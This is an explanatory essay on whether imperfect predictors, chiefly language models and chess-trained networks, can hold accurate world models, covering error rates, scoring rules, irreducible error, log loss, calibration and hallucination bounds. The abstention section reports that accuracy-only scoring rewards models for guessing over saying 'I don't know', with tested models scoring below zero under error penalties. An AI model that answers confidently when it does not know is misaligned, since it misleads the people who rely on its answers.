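# Can an imperfect predictor have an accurate world model? What error rates do and do not show

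## What is claimed when a predictor is said to have an accurate world model?

A predictor is a system that takes in what has happened so far and gives an answer, or a probability, for what comes next. Weather forecasting programs are predictors. So are language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from large bodies of text to predict how a text continues. Both are sometimes wrong. Some people take a language model's mistakes as proof that it has no model of the world the text describes, while others see them as normal for a system whose model is roughly right.

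Suppose a program learns chess only from lists of moves such as e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, where each item gives the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. It never sees a board or the rules. After training, someone gives it the first part of games it has not seen before and asks for the next move. It names a legal move 99 times out of 100, but the other time it moves a rook through a pawn.

Real networks are about this accurate. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small networks on chess move lists, using several training recipes. On their test games, the networks with the smallest training sets named a legal move 94.65% to 96.71% of the time, and those with the largest did so 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

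An observer who sees only the program's move in the hundredth case can't tell what went wrong. The program may have no record of where the pieces stand and rely on familiar sequences, which fail once a game departs from them. It may have a record with the pawn one square out of place. It may have the position right but a faulty version of the rule for rooks. Or it may have both right, but have followed a habit from thousands of similar games in which that rook had an open file.

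### Two uses of "world model"

All four explanations refer to the *state* of the game, which is everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly uses the word for whatever summarises the information needed to predict the future. In chess the state is mostly the arrangement of pieces, but it also includes whose turn it is, whether each king may still castle, and some of the game's history. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* that a proper chess program has to remember earlier positions, because a position that occurs three times makes the game a draw.

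A *world model* is information in a system about the states of some domain and how they change, from which one can derive predictions. This definition is deliberately broad because the literature has no agreed one. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term lacks a precise meaning, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes three different definitions and adds a fourth from a neighbouring field. The two uses that matter most here are a representation of past and present states and a predictive model of the future. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which made the phrase popular in modern machine learning, says an agent benefits from having good versions of both. Later authors have tended to use the term for only one of them.

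**A representation of the present state.** This is the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) adopt in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They illustrate it with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The world $w$ is a real living room, and the robot's camera turns it into an image $\alpha(w)$. The first part of the robot's network turns the image into internal activity $f_1(\alpha(w))$. Now take a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it, and call that simplified description of the room $\varphi(w)$. The network contains the floor plan as a world model if some simple function $g$ reads it off the internal activity:

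$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

The function $g$ must be simple because a sufficiently elaborate one could work out the floor plan from the raw camera image, with no contribution from the network. For the same reason, Li and colleagues add further conditions. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the floor plan directly from the input, and it counts as causal only if it affects what the network does.

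**A model of how states change.** Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, want something an agent could plan with, so knowing the present state isn't enough for them. Write $P_{ss'}(a)$ for the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A world model in their sense is any approximation $\hat{P}$ to these transition probabilities with error at most $\epsilon$:

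$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon.$$

If the vacuum cleaner drives forward on a thick carpet, it might advance one tile with probability 0.9 and stick with probability 0.1. A model that puts these at 0.85 and 0.15 has an error of 0.05. (The paper goes on to prove theorems that tie an agent's success at long tasks to the size of $\epsilon$.)

A system can have either kind of model without the other. The vacuum cleaner might locate itself perfectly but have no information about what driving forward does on carpet. Or it might have excellent transition probabilities but be wrong about which room it is in. The rook's move through the pawn could come from a mistake about the state, such as omitting the pawn from the board, or from a mistake about how states may change, such as a wrong rule for rooks.

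Under both definitions, whether a predictor has a world model depends on how much error is allowed. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with $\epsilon = 1$ any set of numbers between 0 and 1 would qualify, and the claim is informative only when $\epsilon$ is reasonably small. Li and colleagues write their definition as an equation, but they concede in an appendix that real networks rarely satisfy equations exactly and that the equality need only hold to a good approximation. How good depends on the context. They find it reasonable that one earlier study inferred a world model from readings well above chance but far from perfect, though they add that such a model may explain only part of what the network does, with miscellaneous rules of thumb explaining the rest.

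Whether a world model counts as accurate also depends on which questions it is meant for. Mitchell describes a scale of models from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, which uses the solar system as its example. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and then an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, which also shows their relative positions at other times. The highest level is a gravitational simulator, which can be used to work out things like what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Even an excellent map can't be used to answer that last question, but it would be odd to call the map inaccurate for that reason.

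### Existence, accuracy and understanding

So someone who says the chess program has an accurate world model makes at least two claims, and listeners often hear a third.

1. *The program has a model.* Somewhere in it there is information about the position, or about how moves change positions, and its answers draw on that information.
2. *The model is accurate.* The information matches the real position and the real rules, to some stated tolerance and over some stated range of positions.
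3. *The program understands chess.*

The third claim is the hardest to define. Mitchell calls "understanding" ill-defined, but thinks one key part of it in humans is having compressed causal models that they can use to simulate events in their minds. On her account, a world model is one part of understanding. Li and colleagues would rather avoid the word. They argue that asking whether a network understands its input causes confusion, and that experiments can settle whether it builds a world model. On either view, evidence for the first claim isn't automatically evidence for the third.

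Accurate answers don't establish the first claim either. Li and colleagues point out that a program could track the tic-tac-toe board with an error rate of zero by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. A complete table for chess would be far too large, but a table could cover the openings. As Marcus observes, only 20 positions are possible after White's first move, and the common replies appear in a great many records. By the middle of a game there are billions of possibilities.

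Now take the argument in the other direction, from mistakes. "Its model is inaccurate" and "it has no model" are different claims, and the first is nearly always true. People have false beliefs about their own home towns and still find their way to work, so an inaccurate model is quite compatible with competence. The second claim is much stronger, and an argument can slide into it without anyone noticing:

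- The program named an illegal move.
- A program with a correct model of the position and the rules, which used that model to choose its answer, would not have done so.
- Therefore the program has no model of the position.

The two premises support only the weaker conclusion that the program has no model, has one that is incorrect in some respect, or has a correct one that it didn't rely on for this answer. Concluding that it has no model requires an extra premise, such as that anything that counts as a model would have covered this position. That premise may be true in a given case, but it needs its own defence.

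A blog post by the programmer yosefk (2025), *LLMs aren't world models*, argues from a language model's errors that it lacks a world model. He played chess against the model and deliberately chose weak, unusual moves. Its replies were decent until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that wasn't there. In a later attempt it lost track of the board by move 9. He concludes that language models have not learned that legal play requires knowing where the pieces are. The knight error shows that the model's information about the position was wrong or unused by move 10, but not that the model had no such information at move 5. His better evidence is that a friend who played standard openings had come away impressed. If failures cluster where memorised games run out, that pattern is evidence against a world model beyond the fact that failures occur.

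If someone who believes a predictor has a world model answers every mistake with "nobody's model is perfect", then no mistake could count against the claim. To avoid this, they have to say in advance how accurate the model is supposed to be and over which positions, or find evidence for it other than the predictor's answers, for example by examining the network's internal activity.

### An error rate needs a set of cases and a scoring rule

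The *error rate* is the share of a stated set of cases that the predictor gets wrong. The term has no meaning until someone specifies the set, so "99% accurate" describes the program and a test together.

Imagine a predictor, A, that names a legal move in 99% of common positions and in 40% of rare ones. If a fraction $r$ of the test positions are rare, its score is

$$0.99(1 - r) + 0.40r = 0.99 - 0.59r.$$

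Predictor B is slightly worse on common positions and much better on rare ones: it gets 98.4% of both.

| Rare positions in the test | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 69.5% | 98.4% |
| All | 40.0% | 98.4% |

With no rare positions, A looks like the better predictor, and at 1% the two are indistinguishable. Ordinary games contain few rare positions almost by definition, so a test that samples them will fall in the top rows of the table. Such a test is good for measuring how the program will do in ordinary games, but poor for finding out whether it has the rules of chess, since those apply equally to every position.

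The same thing happens with real networks. Balogh and Jelasity tested one of theirs, trained on 16 million human games, against an opponent that played random legal moves. The same network made an illegal move at some point in about 11% of games that started from ten-move openings taken from the training games, and in about 50% of games that started from 60 random legal moves.

These percentages count whole games, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures of 99.75% and above, which count single moves. A program that is right on 99% of moves, with independent errors, would get through 40 moves without an illegal one only about 67% of the time ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$). The *scoring rule* defines what a right answer is and how to count them, and changing it can affect the result as much as changing the set of positions. For example, a program that always opens with the king's pawn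 makes no errors on the first move if "right" means "legal", but if "right" means "the move this player actually chose", it is wrong in every game that opens some other way.

The result also depends on how one picks a single answer from a predictor's probabilities. The 11% above comes from always taking the network's top choice. When Balogh and Jelasity instead picked at random among its four most likely continuations, in proportion to their probabilities, the figure rose to about 25%.

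*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in leading language models, using 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% under a strict rule that required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of a question. They scored 100% under a lenient rule that credits one success among several attempts. All three results are legitimate, so an argument from these models' mistakes, or from their lack of them, depends on which scoring rule is chosen.

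### What people conclude from errors

Some writers hold that certain kinds of error show that a system lacks an accurate world model. Marcus allows that a world model need not be complete or fully accurate, but he requires it to be stable and trustworthy. In mid-2025 he cited a chatbot that correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. He concludes that the system repeats the rules without ever building a proper model of the board. yosefk agrees and rejects the excuse that people blunder too. He thinks someone who really knew the material would get it right if enough money depended on it.

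Others think errors only limit how accurate the model is. The philosopher Ben Levinstein told Communications of the ACM, in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, that language models hold partial hypotheses about how some parts of the world work, alongside shallower rules of thumb. On this view, a system can have a real model and still make egregious mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a similar view of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He gave a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had used against GPT-3. She got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%, and Alexander asked whether Marcus would say that she lacked a world model too.

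A third group thinks that we can infer little from errors until we know what caused them. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, what a system can do under good conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A student may pass without knowing the subject by cheating, or fail despite knowing it well because of anxiety, and psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models almost always allow only for the first. These researchers look for the trick behind a good score but take a bad one at face value. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, adds that critics may require near-perfect scores before crediting a network with human-like competence in grammar, while dismissing human speakers' slips as irrelevant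 to those speakers' competence.

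## Would a perfect model ever be wrong, and is never erring the right standard?

Demanding near-perfect scores makes sense only where a perfect model would achieve them, and in many domains it wouldn't. Suppose a bent coin lands heads on 70% of tosses, at random. A predictor that has this probability exactly right, and has to name the result of each toss, does best by answering "heads" every time. It will be wrong on about 30% of tosses, even though its model of the coin can't be improved.

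This 30% is an *irreducible error*, the error that remains even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. More generally, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of answer $y$ given the information $x$ that the predictor has. The best single answer is the likeliest one, so the irreducible error in that case is

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x),$$

and for a whole test it is the average of this quantity over the cases.

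Irreducible error can come from hidden facts as well as from chance. The top card of a shuffled pack is already fixed, but a person who sees only its back will name it wrongly 51 times out of 52, while a person who has peeked will always get it right. So two predictors can face the same event with different irreducible errors. Predictors of text often lack relevant facts too. The next word of a diary may depend on what the writer had for lunch, which nothing earlier on the page reveals. A chess program that predicts players' moves has the same problem. If 60% of players would castle in some position and 40% would push a pawn, the program's best guess is castling, and it will be wrong 40% of the time even with a flawless model of the board and the rules.

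Instead of giving the likeliest answer, language models often *sample*, which means that they draw an answer at random in proportion to its probability. A sampler with a perfect model of the bent coin answers "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time, so it is wrong on

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$$

of tosses, compared with 30% for the predictor that always gives the likeliest answer. Sampling is a bad way to guess the next toss but a good way to produce a realistic record of 100 tosses, which should contain about 70 heads and not 100.

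Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, draw a similar contrast between predicting text and generating it. Their example is a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write "tuna sandwich". But a program that composes such sentences will nearly always produce false ones, even if its probabilities are excellent.

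### What the error rate leaves out

Suppose a second predictor has a slightly wrong model of the coin, in which heads has probability 0.6. It also answers "heads" every time, so its error rate is the same 30%. To tell the two predictors apart, we have to score their probabilities. *Log loss* gives a predictor a penalty of $-\log_2 q(y)$ bits, where $q(y)$ is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is one bit if that probability was 1/2, three bits if it was 1/8, and infinite if it was 0.

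If the true probabilities are $p(y)$, the average cost is $\sum_y p(y)\log_2 \frac{1}{q(y)}$. Because $\frac{1}{q} = \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{p}{q}$, this splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y p(y)\log_2 \frac{1}{q(y)} = \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y)}}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The *entropy* doesn't contain $q$ at all, so nothing about the predictor can change it. It is the irreducible part of the log loss. The *divergence* is the extra cost of having the wrong probabilities. It can't be negative, because $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, which gives

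$$\sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = -\sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \ge -\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_y q(y) = 0.$$

Equality holds only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every outcome. For the bent coin the figures are as follows.

| Probability given to heads | Error rate of the likeliest answer | Average log loss (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 30% | 0.989 | 0.107 |
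| 0.60 | 30% | 0.912 | 0.031 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 1.103 | 0.222 |
| 0.99 | 30% | 2.003 | 1.122 |

All five predictors have the same error rate, although the last assigns tails a probability of only 1%. The gap between the 0.6 model and the true one is 0.031 bits per toss, which averages 31 bits over 1,000 tosses. With a gap of 31 bits, the true model assigned the actual record about $2^{31}$, or two billion, times as much probability as the 0.6 model did.

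Nobody knows the entropy of real text. Researchers can measure a language model's total log loss, but not how much of it a perfect predictor would also incur. Comparing two predictors on the same text avoids this problem, since the entropy cancels out of the difference between their losses.

Another way to check probabilities is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and Vempala use an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. They note that calibration is a minimal requirement. A forecaster who gives the annual average every day is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

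A predictor can be calibrated and still lack information about the state of the world. Say someone picks one of two coins at random before each toss. The silver coin lands heads 90% of the time and the copper coin 50% of the time. Predictor C ignores the colour and always gives heads a probability of 0.7, while predictor D uses 0.9 for silver and 0.5 for copper. Both are calibrated, and if both always answer "heads", both are wrong on 30% of tosses. Of these three measures, only log loss shows that D has information C lacks, at 0.73 bits per toss for D and 0.88 for C.

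### Errors a learner has to make

Most predictors have to learn the true probabilities, and while learning they make errors that a finished model would avoid. The number of these errors depends on how much there is to learn.

Suppose that chance plays no part and that one of $N$ candidate hypotheses is exactly right. The *halving algorithm* answers each question by a majority vote of the surviving hypotheses, then discards those that voted for the wrong answer. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the survivors voted for that answer, so at least half of them go. The true hypothesis always survives, so the total number of mistakes is at most

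$$\log_2 N.$$

With a million hypotheses, that is 19 mistakes over an unlimited number of questions.

The bound doesn't fix when the mistakes happen. The last two surviving hypotheses about chess might differ only over *en passant*, a special pawn capture that is legal for a single turn after an enemy pawn advances two squares. The algorithm could answer a million questions correctly before that difference matters, and then get one wrong. Those correct answers would show that the remaining hypotheses agree about common positions, but not that they agree everywhere.

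The halving algorithm fails for coins, where a single unlucky toss could lead it to discard the truth. A Bayesian learner lowers the weight of a hypothesis instead. It gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a starting weight $w_\nu$, with weights that add up to 1, and predicts with the weighted average $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$. If $\mu$ is the true hypothesis, then for any sequence of outcomes $x$,

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x),$$

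because the right-hand side is one term of the sum. Taking logarithms, the learner's total log loss can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence.

Suppose the learner starts with 99 equally weighted hypotheses about the bent coin, from 1% heads to 99% heads. Its total excess loss will be at most $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ bits, however many times the coin is tossed. The fixed model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 starts much closer to the truth, but its expected excess loss grows by 0.031 bits with every toss. After 213 tosses, that expected loss is greater than the learner's maximum.

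Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, extended this idea to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. His predictor gives a hypothesis $\mu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next symbol is a 1 at step $t$, and $\xi_t$ the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives. He proved in 1978 that the total expected squared error is finite:

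$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2} K(\mu).$$

The bound follows from the previous one because the squared gap between two such probabilities is at most half their divergence, measured in natural logarithms. If the shortest program for the world's probabilities is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347. Infinitely many nonnegative terms can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero, so the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones.

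A good learner therefore still makes mistakes, though their sum is finite. Solomonoff's predictor can't run on any real computer, so real systems can only approximate it. The bound also covers only the gap between the predicted and true probabilities. Even after that gap has closed, a predictor of the bent coin will be wrong on 30% of tosses.

### Must a good predictor of text produce falsehoods?

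Kalai and Vempala apply this kind of reasoning to *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements from a language model. Their setting is deliberately favourable to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world doesn't change, and no prompt is misleading. The facts are arbitrary, like who ate what for lunch, so nobody could work them out from other facts.

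Suppose that 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses this share to estimate how often the next document will contain a fact missing from the training data, which here is about 20% of the time. A calibrated model therefore has to put about 20% of its probability on statements missing from the training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that 20% will go to false statements.

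Kalai and Vempala turn this into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability over training sets of $n$ documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of one-off facts} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The bound assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. "Calibration" here applies to whole pieces of information, not single words. This distinction matters because old programs that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word, but hardly ever produced a convincing falsehood, since most of their output was gibberish. Kalai and Vempala also show that the general bound cannot be much higher, because a program that memorises the training facts and mixes in random unseen statements at the right rate is nearly calibrated, and its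 hallucination rate is no higher than the share of one-off facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". They start from a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, where half of the test items are true training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, then

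$$\text{rate of generated errors} \ge 2 \times \text{rate of sorting errors} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - m.$$

The last term, $m$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Kalai and colleagues argue that training on log loss should make $m$ small. If $m$ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and rescaling the total to 1 would reduce the loss, so training would not have reached a minimum.

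For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they derive a bound in terms of the share $s$ of one-off facts among $N$ training examples:

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - m,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With $s = 0.20$, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only ten thousand examples the third term is about 0.90, and the bound is empty.

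The word "must" therefore depends on several conditions, and dropping any one of them can remove the falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later pointed out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a perfect predictor with infinite error-free training data would generate no falsehoods. It would still often be wrong about which true sentence comes next. A program could also avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. The 2025 paper's example is a database of answers with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to everything else.

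For this reason Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have had the first stage of training on text but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before those later stages and less so afterward. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations in which the rate of falsehoods rose roughly in line with the share of one-off facts. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made calibration worse but halved the falsehoods in some cases. So a change can make a system worse at predicting text but more reliable on facts.

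Abstaining pays only if the scoring rule allows for it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for errors ($L = 0$), so any guess is worth making. With a penalty of $L = 3$, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on a test of 4,326 short factual questions. One answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. The researchers also told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct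 answer. This creates the same incentives as deducting 3 or 9 points for an error, and on that equivalent scale all four scored below zero, the score they would have received for never answering.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. These claims are compatible because abstaining leaves a question unanswered, which lowers accuracy without adding a wrong answer.

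A forum post, *Paper close reading*, raises several doubts about the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper. Its author suspects that the link between generating and sorting is trivial, since any probability model can be turned into a sorter by picking a threshold. The proof does work that way, but the inequality only connects the two tasks, and the paper's substance is the further claim that no sorter can recognise arbitrary facts it has never seen. The post also objects that some errors have nothing to do with uncertainty, such as a lost minus sign in an otherwise correct solution to a quadratic equation. That seems right, and the 2025 paper has a separate category for errors due to poor models. The post's author also repeated the paper's demonstration of asking models for Adam Kalai's birthday. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both replied that they didn't know. The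 default DeepSeek model still gave wrong dates three times in a row, though it replied that it didn't know when the prompt offered that option.

These falsehoods are poor evidence that a language model has no world model. A wrong birthday shows that the system lacked one arbitrary fact and answered anyway. In the original demonstration, an earlier DeepSeek model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January when asked for a birthday. All three were real dates in the requested format, so the errors don't show whether it has an accurate model of the calendar.

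### Could anything meet the standard of never erring?

A predictor that is part of the world it predicts can't answer every question about that world correctly. Suppose a chatbot is asked whether the next word it prints will be "no", and it must answer with one word, "yes" or "no". Either answer would be false, "yes" because the word it printed wasn't "no", and "no" because it was. In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved a general version of this result for devices that observe, predict or remember. It holds whatever the laws of physics are and however much computing power the device has.

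A predictor's size also limits what it can predict. A predictor inside a world has fewer possible states than the world does, so it must represent some different states of the world in the same way. If two of those lead to different futures, the predictor will be wrong about at least one of them. It could still be right about everything that doesn't depend on the missing detail. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without tracking each atom of the Moon, and a computer has more than enough memory to store a chess position.

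A third obstacle comes from computability theory. Imamura (2026) explains in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that a program that has to answer every yes-or-no question in certain formal domains must get some wrong. One example is the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. A system that may abstain can avoid false answers, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. If a formal theory is consistent and rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one.

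*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs under some standard of correctness. It disputes the conclusion some writers have drawn from such theorems, that we have to live with language models' falsehoods. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a program that fails on every input longer than a million characters fails on infinitely many, yet may never receive one in use. The paper proves that, given prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of error as close to zero as one likes. It concludes that if a system often fails in practice, the fault lies in its data or its algorithm. The impossibility theorems rule out a predictor that never errs about anything,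 but they don't show that a model must make errors such as moving a rook through a pawn in chess.

Even if a predictor did meet the standard in some domain, testing couldn't establish it. Suppose it makes no errors in 1,000 independent trials. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

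A perfect score on 1,000 trials still allows an error rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chess program would make an illegal move in about 11% of games in which it moved 40 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without an error, and the result would apply only to cases from the same source as the test. If a chess program has explicit rules, an engineer could instead prove from the code that every move is legal, but that evidence would come from inside the system rather than from its record.

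Even a perfect record might not show how a system produces its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints its next line. It would pass any conversation test within the time limit. Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

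No one could build Block's machine, because the number of conversations is far too large. Block needed only its logical possibility, but for practical purposes the size is important. A table that covers every sum of two 20-digit numbers would need nearly $10^{40}$ entries. If a system adds randomly chosen pairs of such numbers correctly, we can rule out a table of answers. Error-free performance is thus better evidence of a model when the cases are too numerous and varied to store. (Exactly correct continuations from every state would, by a proof discussed later, guarantee that the predictor had recovered the rules, but a finite test can't show that it gives them.)

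People don't meet the standard of never erring either. The laws of chess include penalties for illegal moves, which would be pointless if players who know the rules always followed them. Adults who can add sometimes forget to carry a digit. So a system can have a world model and still err, but a human error rate isn't enough to show that a machine has one, since the machine may reach that rate without one.

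For language models, perfection would be a superhuman standard. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that perfectly predicting the text on the internet is harder than being one of the people who wrote it. For example, some web page probably lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The writer could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper would require knowledge that the scientists lacked before they ran the experiment. Human error also makes prediction harder, because a tired writer needs no special skill to make a mistake, but a predictor needs a good model of the writer to expect that particular mistake.

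Critics replied that the best possible performance on a task tells us little about what a real network will learn from it. Some added that human brains also predict sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard. Both replies are compatible with Yudkowsky's more modest point that training to predict text can reward abilities beyond those of humans. His argument also shows that a false statement can be a correct prediction. If most people who write about a topic share a misconception, an accurate predictor of their text will reproduce it. The predictor's model of how people write may then contain no error, even though the text is wrong about the world.

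### Where every mistake needs an explanation

Never erring is a much more reasonable standard in a closed domain with fixed rules. The earlier moves in a chess game determine which moves are legal next, just as two numbers determine their sum. Given that information, the answer has zero entropy, so the irreducible error is also zero. A predictor that had a perfect model, used it correctly and always gave its most likely answer would score 100%. Kalai and Vempala say that their lower bound gives no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523. Uncertainty in the world can't explain a system's errors on these facts.

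A system may err because it cannot represent the relevant state. Kalai and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a *trigram model*, which predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model must treat them identically. If the prompts are equally common and these are the only two possible answers, its error rate must be at least 50%, whatever its training data. In this case, the errors do show that the model fails to represent who the sentence is about.

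In other cases the information is present but hard to use. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, such as "EEP", and Kalai and colleagues think this makes letters hard to count. The contrast between the two models suggests that a model can miscount letters even when its training data included the spelling.

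Fixed rules don't always make the right answer easy to compute, either. In the prime-number example, the product determines the factors, but finding them can take far more computation than a predictor has available. Imamura notes that the impossibility results above don't apply to some formal theories, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, where a procedure can settle every question. He adds that an actual language model doesn't necessarily follow such a procedure just because one exists. Listing the legal moves in a chess position is an easy computation, so neither the impossibility results nor the shortage of computation applies.

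One should check that an answer was wrong before looking for a cause inside the system. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that automatic grading can reject a valid answer whose wording isn't in the answer key. This risk is common with factual questions but small with legal moves, because a short program can check whether a move is legal.

Sampling can also produce errors that choosing the most likely answer would avoid. Suppose a network trained on game records puts 0.5% of its probability on illegal moves and divides the other 99.5% among legal moves in the same proportions as human players. If it samples its moves, about one in 200 will be illegal. Its divergence from the human distribution is only $\log_2(1/0.995) \approx 0.007$ bits per move. By comparison, a position in which players are equally likely to choose any of four good moves has an entropy of two bits.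 Removing the last illegal moves would therefore lower the training log loss very little, even though uncertainty about the players can't explain those moves.

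## In what sense can a model that is wrong in places be accurate?

If a chess program's internal record has a pawn one square out of place, calling the record inaccurate assumes that it is about the board. A sceptic could say that the program has no record of the board, only internal activity that often accompanies certain positions. So before asking how accurate a faulty model is, we need to know what makes it a model of anything.

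### Only a representation can be mistaken

Smoke means fire, and the rings in a tree stump mean that the tree was a certain age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts this kind of meaning with that of a sentence such as "Colleen currently has measles". Smoke means fire in this sense only if there was a fire, but the sentence means the same thing even when Colleen is healthy and the sentence is false. Many philosophers regard this capacity for error as essential to representation, according to the same encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

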